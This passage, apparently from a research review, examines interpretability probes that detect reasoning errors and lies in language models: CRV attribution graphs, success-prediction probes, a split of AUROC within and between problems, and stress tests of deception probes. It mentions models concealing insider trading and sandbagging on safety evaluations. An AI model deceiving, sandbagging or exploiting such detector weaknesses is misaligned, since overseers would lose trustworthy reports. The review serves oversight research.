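### Detection and false alarms

CRV had a higher AUROC than every baseline on all three tasks:

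| Task | Steps | Wrong steps | CRV | Best baseline | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 0.7587 | 0.5881 | 0.5363 |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 0.9247 | 0.7645 | 0.5441 |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 0.7017 | 0.6255 | 0.5602 |

The best baselines use only the model's output. They are the probability of the top token for Boolean steps and the energy, a score computed from all the logits, for the other two tasks. The trained probes took the average activation over the step as input and did barely better than chance. On Boolean and GSM8K steps, they worked best on the token embeddings, before any processing by the model. Probes this weak are an easy comparison for CRV. The type of classifier matters less, since logistic regression on the graph statistics reached 0.764, 0.895 and 0.738 on the three tasks.

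CRV's precision is low because wrong steps are so rare. If a share $\pi$ of steps is wrong, and the detector flags a share TPR of the wrong steps and FPR of the correct ones, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

CRV flags 79% of correct Boolean steps when it is set to catch 95% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 steps, 200 are wrong, and CRV flags 190 of them along with about 79,000 correct steps. Its precision is 0.24%, hardly better than the 0.2% expected from flagging steps at random. Even a detector that caught as many wrong steps but flagged only 1% of correct ones would have a precision of 16%.

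Averaged over all thresholds, CRV's precision was 1.0% on Boolean steps, 28.9% on arithmetic and 14.3% on GSM8K. Random guessing would give about 0.25%, 1.2% and 6.5%. The arithmetic result is a large improvement, but the Boolean detector would have little practical use. The Boolean scores are also imprecise because the test set has only about 50 wrong Boolean steps.

### No universal signature of error

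If wrong steps looked alike inside the model, a classifier trained on one task should work on the others. Zhao and colleagues tested every combination and reported these AUROCs:

| Trained on | Boolean test | Arithmetic test | GSM8K test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.7587 | 0.6959 | 0.4437 |
| Arithmetic | 0.6158 | 0.9247 | 0.5704 |
| GSM8K | 0.4577 | 0.5511 | 0.7017 |
| All three | 0.6518 | 0.9051 | 0.7062 |

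Classifiers trained on Boolean expressions did worse than chance on GSM8K, and the reverse was also true, so some of the patterns that indicate an error in one task may indicate a correct step in the other. Transfer between Boolean and arithmetic expressions was better. Both tasks involve simplifying nested brackets, so the classifier may have learned something about that format rather than about errors in general. Training on all three tasks gave good results on arithmetic and GSM8K, but the classifier could have learned a separate pattern for each task instead of a common one.

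Zhao and colleagues also plotted the statistics in two dimensions. The wrong steps formed a dense group inside a wider spread of correct steps, and the researchers call the area without errors a "zone of computational integrity". But correct steps outnumber wrong ones by at least 14 to 1, so they would cover a wider area of the plot even if both groups had the same distribution.

In *CodeCircuit*, a follow-up study, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the method to single lines of code written by Gemma-2-2B and found similarly weak transfer. The AUROC was 0.799 for Python, 0.681 for Java and 0.722 for C++, and no baseline exceeded 0.591. When they trained on one language and tested on another, the AUROC fell to between 0.532 and 0.622. They interpret this as evidence of "universal structural pathologies", but scores this close to chance suggest that most of the signal is specific to each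 language. *CodeCircuit* is also not an independent replication, because Zheng Zhao is a lead author of both papers. Its labels come from GPT-4o's judgement rather than from running the code, and it doesn't compare the method with a trained probe.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails (2026)* also uses attribution graphs, but their nodes are token positions at each layer instead of transcoder features, so it does not test the same signature.

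### What else the graphs may measure

Some graph statistics depend on how much text the model has processed. Zhao and colleagues list the total number of active features among the statistics that clearly separate correct from wrong steps on GSM8K. Each token can have up to 4,096 active features (128 in each of 32 layers), and if the total covers the whole text, it is almost the same as a token count. The classifier may therefore partly be using the length of the text or the position of the step.

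The judge's instructions for GSM8K require it to mark introductory phrases and accurate restatements of the problem as correct, so a classifier could also do better than chance just by telling these steps apart from calculations.

Zhao and colleagues controlled for one kind of difficulty by scoring the methods separately on arithmetic expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and CRV still did best at each length. But steps within the same expression can still differ in number size, bracket depth and the amount of preceding text.

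Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that much of the signal exists before the error. They built the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the next one. The AUROC was still 0.860 on arithmetic and 0.687 on Boolean expressions, and on GSM8K it was 0.703, slightly higher than with the usual graph. They suggest that this earlier graph may reflect the model's plans, but it could equally reflect how difficult the next step is.

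The usual graph has a different weakness. It explains the model's prediction at the last token of the finished step, which after "7 \* 14 = 98" is a prediction of what follows 98. The graph can contain signs of the mistake, but it does not directly trace the choice to multiply. Some of what the classifier detects may be the model's response to a wrong line it has just written.

Output confidence is easier to assess, because the statistics include the top token's probability and the prediction's entropy. Removing these and the node counts lowered the arithmetic AUROC only from 0.925 to 0.896, so they can't explain most of the result. But confidence also affects the graph indirectly. The software traces back from as many next tokens as it takes to reach 95% of the probability, up to ten, so an uncertain prediction can produce a larger graph with a different shape.

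The substitute model may also create differences between the groups. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues on a small 18-layer model, a substitute built from their best transcoders picked the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Per-layer transcoders, the type that CRV uses, did worse. The software behind CRV, *circuit-tracer*, includes error nodes in its graphs to account for the part of the computation that the transcoders miss. But CRV's classifier uses the influence of those nodes as a statistic, so it might flag steps because the transcoders reproduce them badly. On one deliberately garbled prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found that almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes.

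Zhao and colleagues report how well the transcoders trained, but not whether they reproduce correct steps better than wrong ones. Removing all the node statistics, including those for the error nodes, lowered the arithmetic AUROC to 0.883, so the other statistics are enough for good detection, but poor reconstruction could affect those too. For a different comparison, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) measures how often the substitute and the original model agree on the next token, and how far their probabilities differ, at each model size. Running the same check on correct and wrong steps would show whether the substitute matches the original more closely on one than the other.

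The graph may also change when researchers train the transcoders again. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders from separate training runs in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). Of 128,000 features, about as many as in CRV, only 16,500 had a close match in another run, and these accounted for 21.6% of activations. Zhao and colleagues found that further training on chat data hardly changed CRV's AUROC, but they did not report results for transcoders trained from a new random start.

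The most useful additional control would measure how much adding the graph statistics improves a classifier based only on the step's length, position, operators, number sizes and output probabilities. Li and colleagues did this for other errors.

### Two corrected steps

Zhao and colleagues also changed single features to see whether this would correct an error. When the model evaluated the expression (7\*((5+9)+7)), CRV flagged a premature multiplication, and the researchers found a highly active feature in the last layer that they associated with multiplication. They ran the model again up to the error and set this feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and 7 \* 21 = 147, which is correct.

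In the other example, the model had to evaluate (-(5+(4\*9))). It correctly reached 41 inside the brackets, but then subtracted 41 from −1 and answered −42. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the model had failed to treat the minus sign as multiplication by −1. When they strengthened a multiplication feature just before the wrong step, the model multiplied 41 by −1 and answered −41.

These repairs show that changing one feature can be enough to correct a step, but they don't show why the step went wrong. A feature in the last layer acts almost directly on the choice of the next token, so suppressing it may only have made "Multiply" less likely than "Add". Forbidding the word "Multiply" could have had the same effect. The researchers also knew the correct operation when they chose what to change, and they suppressed multiplication in one example but strengthened it in the other.

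The repairs also don't validate most of the graph statistics. The researchers found the feature in the first example through its high activation, but neither experiment changed the graph's density or path lengths to test whether these affect the answer.

Zhao and colleagues describe the repairs as a proof of concept. They do not report how many other features or errors they tried, so the two examples give no success rate. They also do not report what happened when they changed random features. In one worked example from He and colleagues, suppressing a feature changed "high = mid" to the correct "high = mid - 1" in a binary search. They also mention successful repairs by strengthening features, but do not say how many.

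Researchers may be able to test some of these features without a substitute model. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features in late layers closely match a single neuron in the original model. If the multiplication feature is one of them, researchers could silence the matching neuron in the unmodified Llama.

To measure the repair's success rate, researchers would have to apply one fixed rule to every step that CRV flags, compare the results with those from changing equally active features in the same layer, and count the correct steps that the rule makes wrong. There could be many of these, because at the threshold that catches 95% of arithmetic errors, about 97% of the flagged steps are already correct, and some of them need the multiplication that the repair would suppress.

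## Long reasoning that ends in a wrong answer

The expressions in the previous section take only a few steps to evaluate. On harder problems, a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, called a trace, before it answers, and researchers usually grade only the final answer. Several groups have trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether a trace will end in the right answer. They report AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, in one case using activations from only the first four tokens.

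Scores this high could have two explanations. The probe may detect that this particular attempt is going wrong, which would help explain the failure. Or it may detect only that the problem is hard for the model, in which case it would give the same warning for a successful attempt at the same problem.

### Predicting success before the first word

A probe can predict whether a model will answer a question correctly before the model has written anything. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It then took the difference-of-means direction between questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong.

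The direction, found using TriviaQA, had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on new questions from that set. It also predicted whether a model would name the right country for a city (0.73 to 0.88) and get simple sums right (0.78 to 0.86). On GSM8K's word problems, its AUROC was 0.50 to 0.60, little better than guessing.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent success at recalling facts and success at mathematical reasoning differently. Another possibility is that the direction mostly tracks how familiar a question's content is, much as the known-entity features in Gemma 2 do. Familiarity helps predict whether a model can recall a fact, but it is little help in predicting whether the model will get through a multi-step calculation. On trivia, a classifier given only the question's text did better than the direction in five of the six models, although it transferred worse to most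 other topics.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. These also read the activations before the first word of the answer, and they reached an AUROC above 0.7 in ten of fifteen settings, usually ahead of classifiers that used the question's words or its length. The predictions got worse as the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort:

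| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Probe's AUROC | Rank correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The AUROC is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so that part of the average depends on two failures. The rank correlation comes from a separate set of almost 3,000 competition problems and falls in the same way, so the decline is probably real. A natural explanation is that more of the outcome is decided after the probe takes its reading, although a non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort.

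The activations before the first word can also be used to predict how hard people find a problem. On the competition problems, whose difficulty ratings come from students' results, probes predicted the human rating with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64.

All of these probes read the model before it starts sampling, so they give every attempt at a question the same score and cannot explain why one attempt fails where another succeeds. The scores are still enough for choosing between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues weighed each model's predicted success against its cost, and matched the best single model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, at about 70% lower cost.

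### Splitting the AUROC

A probe that reads part of the trace could do better, since attempts at the same problem soon diverge, but it is hard to tell from a single AUROC whether it does. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) both split the AUROC into two parts.

AUROC is the share of success-failure pairs that a score ranks correctly, with ties counting half. Some of these pairs come from the same problem and the rest from different problems. With $N$ for the number of pairs and $W$ for the number ranked correctly,

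$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{W_{\text{same}} + W_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}} = \lambda\,\frac{W_{\text{same}}}{N_{\text{same}}} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{W_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{diff}}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{N_{\text{same}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}$$

The first fraction after $\lambda$ is the AUROC within problems, and the last is the AUROC between problems. The overall, or pooled, AUROC is their average, weighted by the share of pairs of each type.

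Now suppose the score depends only on the problem. Then the two attempts in a same-problem pair have equal scores, so each pair counts as half and the AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. The pooled AUROC can still be as high as $1 - \lambda/2$.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten score 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten score 0. This gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 18 of them, both answers are to the same question, so their scores tie. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × (81/82) = 0.9, although the score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either question.

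In real studies $\lambda$ is much smaller. If problem $i$ has $s_i$ successes and $f_i$ failures, then

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_i s_i f_i}{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)\left(\sum_i f_i\right)}$$

With $m$ problems and the same number of attempts at each, $\lambda$ is at most $1/m$, with equality only if all the problems are equally hard. With 100 problems, at most 1% of the pairs come from the same problem, however many attempts the researchers collect. With one attempt per problem, none do, so a pooled AUROC provides no evidence about whether a probe can distinguish a good attempt from a bad one on the same problem.

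Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler signal, the model's certainty about each next token, averaged over the whole response. Across five models and three benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.583 within questions and 0.801 between questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the between-question figure because 99% of the pairs came from different questions. Some of the gap between the within-question and between-question figures comes from questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, which only the between-question comparison includes. Leaving those questions out reduced a related measure, how well certainty ranks questions by difficulty, from 0.740 to 0.666.

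### The same probe, pooled and within problems

Bulut first tested how well difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 public solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. Bulut scored each solution by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of the problems, there was only one other attempt. This score uses neither the solution nor the wording of the question, yet its AUROC was 0.873, in the middle of the range reported for probes. An AUROC of 0.87 is therefore possible without any information about the attempt itself. This does not prove that the published probes rely on difficulty, because a probe has no access to the results of other attempts.

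Bulut tested an actual probe by reconstructing the one in Joey David's *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), which had an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens. Bulut used a public collection of 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut measured the pooled AUROC on eight attempts per problem, and the AUROC within problems on all the attempts at the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures.

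| Tokens of reasoning written | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The reconstruction reproduces the published result, but the same probe does no better than chance among attempts at the same problem. After four tokens, the interval for this within-problem AUROC runs from 0.466 to 0.527, so if the probe detects anything about the attempt at that stage, the average effect is tiny. The pooled AUROC also falls quickly as the model writes more, though it should rise if the probe were tracking the attempt's progress. Bulut attributes the fall to a trace of the question in the first few activations, which fades as the reasoning continues.

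A probe trained on pooled data is unlikely to learn differences between attempts at the same problem, so Bulut also trained one on activations with each problem's average subtracted. It performed at chance after four tokens and reached 0.556 after 32. Probes trained separately on each of the 22 problems detected a clear early signal in three, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92. Failures were rare in all three, and in two of them the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, as though the model had answered without working the problem out. The problems with the most failures showed no such signal.

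Bulut recomputed the activations with a compressed copy of the model, whose top-ranked token matched the recorded one about 91% of the time. This could obscure a weak signal, although the probe still reproduced the pooled result.

Bulut also ran a preregistered test of whether 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens improve on predictions based on the question alone. The measurements included the model's uncertainty and how far its activations moved from token to token. The test used two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. On the test problems, adding the measurements to the question's features raised the AUROC from 0.828 to 0.853. The gain of 0.026 has an interval from −0.054 to 0.167, so the test found no effect but cannot exclude a fairly large one. It included only 33 runs. For Gemma, the question's features already ranked all 16 runs perfectly, so the measurements could not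 improve the ranking.

### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did find a difference between attempts. Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token, on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to decide from a list of facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

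Kirin had to make sure the probe wasn't just checking an answer the model had already given. An earlier version of the test read everything before the line "FINAL ANSWER", and an audit found that 56% of the answers already contained the correct conclusion by that point. So the new test read only the first 48 tokens and excluded any answer that had already reached a conclusion.

On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Accounting for difficulty removed most of this advantage. On a second set of 1,164 questions, confidence and six facts about the question, such as the length of the proof, gave an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the activations raised it by 0.053, but the interval for this gain just included zero.

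Kirin then compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs that it had not been trained on, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The difficulty of the question cannot explain this result, but the model answering too early might. Across all 237 pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher in 76% of the 185 pairs where the wrong answer came earlier in its response than the right answer did in its own. In the other 52 pairs, it did so in only 52%. Kirin made this check after seeing the results, and 52 pairs are too few to exclude a moderate signal. But the pattern resembles Bulut's two problems with unusually short failures. In both cases, the probe may mainly detect that the model is about to answer too soon.

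A simple classifier that counted the words in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, so the activations were not needed to see this. The result may not generalize either. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% in a closely related model, and both intervals included chance.

Differences between attempts at the same question become easier to detect towards the end. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's certainty over its opening tokens ranked questions by difficulty but was almost useless for ranking answers to the same question. Certainty over the final answer ranked those answers better, though with an AUROC of only 0.633.

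*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied finished programs. Its six main models were diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text instead of adding one token at a time. A probe used to distinguish programs that passed their tests from programs for the same task that failed had AUROCs from about 0.67 to 0.84. Part of the signal remained when the two programs differed only in a detail such as "<" instead of "<=", so the probe was not just responding to style.

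However, the model's confidence was about as informative as the probe. In one diffusion model the probe reached 0.842 and confidence 0.838, and in an ordinary language model the figures were 0.677 and 0.703. The first comparison used only 19 tasks, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer on the same data, which favours the probe. Steering towards the direction for passing programs lowered the success rate from 43% to 39%, and steering away from it lowered it to 30%. A direction that separates good programs from bad ones may be too general to repair a particular bug, because programs need different fixes, such as a new loop condition or a new algorithm.

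### Three kinds of failure

A model can give a wrong answer because it could not solve the problem, because it was unlucky, or because it made one mistake and never recovered. A probe trained on right and wrong answers does not distinguish these cases. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separates them by restarting the model from different points in a failed trace and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

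They divided each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the model answers correctly if it continues from the end of step $t$, where step 0 is the question alone. The researchers estimated this probability from a number of sampled continuations, usually eight. They then took the highest value at that step or any later one, and looked for the first step at which this maximum was 0.1 or less:

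$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \geq t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{lost}} = \min\{t : V^*_t \leq 0.1\}$$

If $t_{\text{lost}}$ is 0, the failure is a capability gap, since the model could not succeed from any point in the trace. If $V^*_t$ never falls to 0.1, the trace is a near miss, because the model could still have succeeded at the end. In all other cases, the model lost the trace at step $t_{\text{lost}}$, the decisive step. (The paper calls this kind of failure a PIT.)

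Suppose that we run eight continuations from each of steps 0 to 5, and that 4, 5, 0, 2, 0 and 0 of them succeed. The success rates are 0.5, 0.625, 0, 0.25, 0 and 0, and the values of $V^*_t$ are 0.625, 0.625, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. The decisive step is step 4. Step 2 is not decisive, even though its success rate is 0, because the model could still succeed from step 3. The decisive step also need not be the first incorrect step, which was the target in the study of reasoning graphs, because a model can make an error and then correct it.

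Subhnil and colleagues applied these definitions to two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They also trained a standard probe to predict from the activations of two middle layers whether the final answer would be right. A failure counts as missed if the probe gave the failed trace at least a 50% chance of being correct. The table shows the miss rates and the share of each kind of failure, and some of its figures are calculated from the published counts.

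| Kind of failure | Share of failures, 8B | Missed, 8B | Missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% | 72% |
| Lost at one step | 38% | 81% | 71% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% | 49% |

The name "capability gap" may be too strong. The original attempts could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each continuation had to finish within 4,096. In one group of problems that Bulut tested, Ministral-3 solved 45% from scratch with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 79% with a limit of 8,192. Some problems that seem beyond Qwen3 may likewise only need a higher token limit.

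Capability gaps also limit what a within-problem comparison can explain, because a problem the model practically never solves has practically no successful attempts to compare with the failures. The comparison therefore covers only near misses and traces that went wrong at one step, which here make up less than half of all failures.

### Why the standard probe misses most failures

The 81% miss rate is partly due to the high base rate of success. The 8B model answered correctly in about 83% of its traces, so the prior odds of success are almost five to one. A well-calibrated probe, whose probabilities match the actual success rates, will give a trace less than a 50% chance of success only if it finds strong evidence of failure. This probe had an AUROC of 0.81, so its evidence was not strong enough for most failed traces.

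The training labels contribute too. The probe gives a prediction after every step, but every step in a trace has the same label, the correctness of the final answer. The prediction that minimizes the training loss is

$$c_t = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid h_1, \dots, h_t)$$

where $h_1$ to $h_t$ are the activations the probe has read so far. A decisive mistake should lower this probability if the activations reveal it, but no label marks where the mistake happened. In practice, the 8B probe's prediction at the decisive step was only about half a percentage point lower than at other steps in similar positions. In the 4B model there was no detectable difference.

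Neither point explains why the probe missed 81% of the traces lost at one step but only 47% of the near misses. Differences in trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the model's best chance of success account for some of the gap. After adjusting for them, Subhnil and colleagues still found a gap of 12.5 percentage points in the 8B model and 3.7 in the 4B model. One plausible reason is that the model is still undecided after a near miss, since it would sometimes reach the right answer if it continued from the end of the trace. After a decisive mistake, almost every continuation is wrong, and a model that has settled on a wrong answer may look much like one that has settled on the right one. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation.

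The pattern also depends on the probe. A second probe read the same two layers, but for failed traces it learned to predict how often continuations succeed. In the 8B model, the standard probe scored a trace lost at one step above a near miss 76% of the time. The second probe did so 40% of the time, so it usually scored the near miss higher. The two probes also differed in other ways, including whether they could read later steps, so the training labels may not be the only cause of the reversal. Still, the standard probe leaves unused some information in the activations about the kind of failure.

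It is uncertain how much the standard probe detects about the attempt itself. Its AUROC of 0.81 is pooled over thousands of problems with mostly four attempts each, so almost none of the pairs of correct and incorrect attempts it compares come from the same problem. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work, reached 0.77. The difference was smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance as evidence that a probe uses information from the activations.

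### Looking for the decisive step

Finding the step where a model's reasoning decisively went wrong would let researchers compare activations just before and just after it. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to identify this step from the complete failed trace, and counted a prediction as correct if it fell within two steps of the labelled one.

Their baseline was a rule that uses only the length of the trace. For a trace with $L$ steps, it chooses

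$$t = \text{round}\big(f\,(L-1)\big)$$

where $f$ is a single number fitted on other traces. The rule works fairly well because decisive steps tend to come late. Half of them come after 70% of the trace in the 4B model and after 75% in the 8B model. The scoring helps as well. A trace of 16,000 tokens has at most 40 steps, and in a trace with 20 steps, the five that count as hits are already a quarter of the total.

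On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the rule found the step in 46.9% of cases and the probe in 46.3%. The probe never beat the rule in ten training runs. The only probe tried in the 8B model was one that predicts success rates, and it found the step in 42.9% of cases, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

For about a third of the traces, either the probe or the rule found the decisive step but not both, so the probe had not simply learned the rule. Averaging the predictions of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the training and by 1.7 in another, although only the first interval excluded zero. The activations therefore seem to contain a little information about the decisive step beyond the length of the trace.

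Noisy labels may hide more of it. If the true chance of success from some point is 20%, eight independent continuations will all fail about one time in six, and the trace will appear lost when it is not. The researchers also tested only about 60% of the steps. They labelled 815 of the failures twice with different numbers of continuations, and 84 changed from one kind to another. A software bug also shifted the positions at which the probe read the recorded activations, so for about half of the traces the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

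Monitoring a model while it is still writing is also difficult because which step counts as decisive depends on what happens later. In the example with eight continuations, the zeros at steps 2 and 4 look the same when they occur, and only the later steps show that the model recovered from the first but not the second. Unless the text so far already determines whether the model will recover, no probe can identify the decisive step with certainty when it occurs.

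Sampling more continuations is an alternative to using the probe. Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that tests every second step and then narrows down the interval in which the trace was lost. The search tested an average of 6.6 points per trace and came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases. The 80.4% can't be compared with the probe's result because the search used the same success rates that had produced the labels.

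## Lies, role-play and honest mistakes

The comparisons so far counted a run as failed if its output was wrong. That standard can't pick out lies, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Suppose someone asks a model whether the Earth travels around the Sun once a year, and it answers no. The same false answer can come about in four ways:

| | What the model believes | Why it answers no |
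|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | No | It has the fact wrong |
| Lie | Yes | It has a reason to mislead the user |
| Role-play | Yes by default, perhaps no in character | The prompt casts it as an ancient astronomer |
| Obedience | Yes | The prompt tells it to answer no to everything |

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, count a false statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, even if the model is obeying an instruction. In everyday usage, a lie normally also requires an intent to deceive. Role-play is harder to classify. Cooney and colleagues note that a model may sincerely adopt a character's beliefs, in which case it isn't lying. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, instead judge every statement by the default assistant's beliefs, because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model has adopted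 the character's. By their standard, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the Earth is flat.

Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so they usually infer them from how the model answers when nothing pushes it towards another answer. These inferences can easily be wrong. One part of Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies by four open models, labels a wrong answer to a hazardous question as a lie if the model answers the same question correctly in harmless contexts. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, its results differed from the key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers, so some answers labelled as lies may be correct.

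Training a model to lie raises a different problem, because it can leave unclear what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may still believe it is blue, may have come to believe it is green, or may have learned to make the claim by reflex, without any belief involved.

### Probes trained on opposite instructions

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried several training contrasts. One presents each true scientific statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest. A logistic-regression probe learns to tell the two conditions apart from the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. Another contrast uses short scenarios in which a character has a reason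 either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The smallest is a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with yes and once with no.

Using the same statement after both instructions stops the probe from relying on the wording of the response. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses this design too, with 306 pairs in which only the user's turn differs. But the "dishonest" response contains nothing false. It is labeled dishonest only because of the instruction, so the probe may learn to detect instructions to deceive instead of deception itself.

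Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore tested their probes on more realistic scenarios, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was the best of their methods at separating deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, but the methods were about equally good at separating deceptive responses from honest ones. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on deception that was not in their training data.

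Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but a response's score is the average over its tokens. Correcting the threshold lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

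Transfer is weaker in other tests. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on the same role-play data. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and 0.606 on sandbagging. Cooney and colleagues tested the instruction-based probe on models they had trained to hide a goal or a belief. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

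### Likelihood, persona and compliance

To find out what such probes detect, von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist who says the 1969 Moon landing was staged. They tested eight earlier probes, plus a version of one adapted to chat.

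In these data the system prompt gives the label away, because only the characters make false statements. So the researchers also placed both answers after the character's prompt. A probe that detects falsehood should still separate them. Then they built three tests in which the true answer lacks a property that usually accompanies truth:

1. **Likelihood.** Models usually give true answers a higher probability. In the original data, the honest response was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. The test is a quiz that awards points for wrong answers, and after sixteen rounds the model strongly expects another wrong answer.
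2. **Persona belief.** The prompt casts the model as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The true answer, 42, contradicts the character's belief.
3. **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the format, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. Other examples require round brackets, so the type of bracket does not reveal the label.

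The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each number is the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones, so a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rate false answers as more honest than true ones.

| What the probe learned to separate | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
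| The same statements in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (logistic regression) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions (principal components) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Yes and no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
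| Yes and no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New training pairs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

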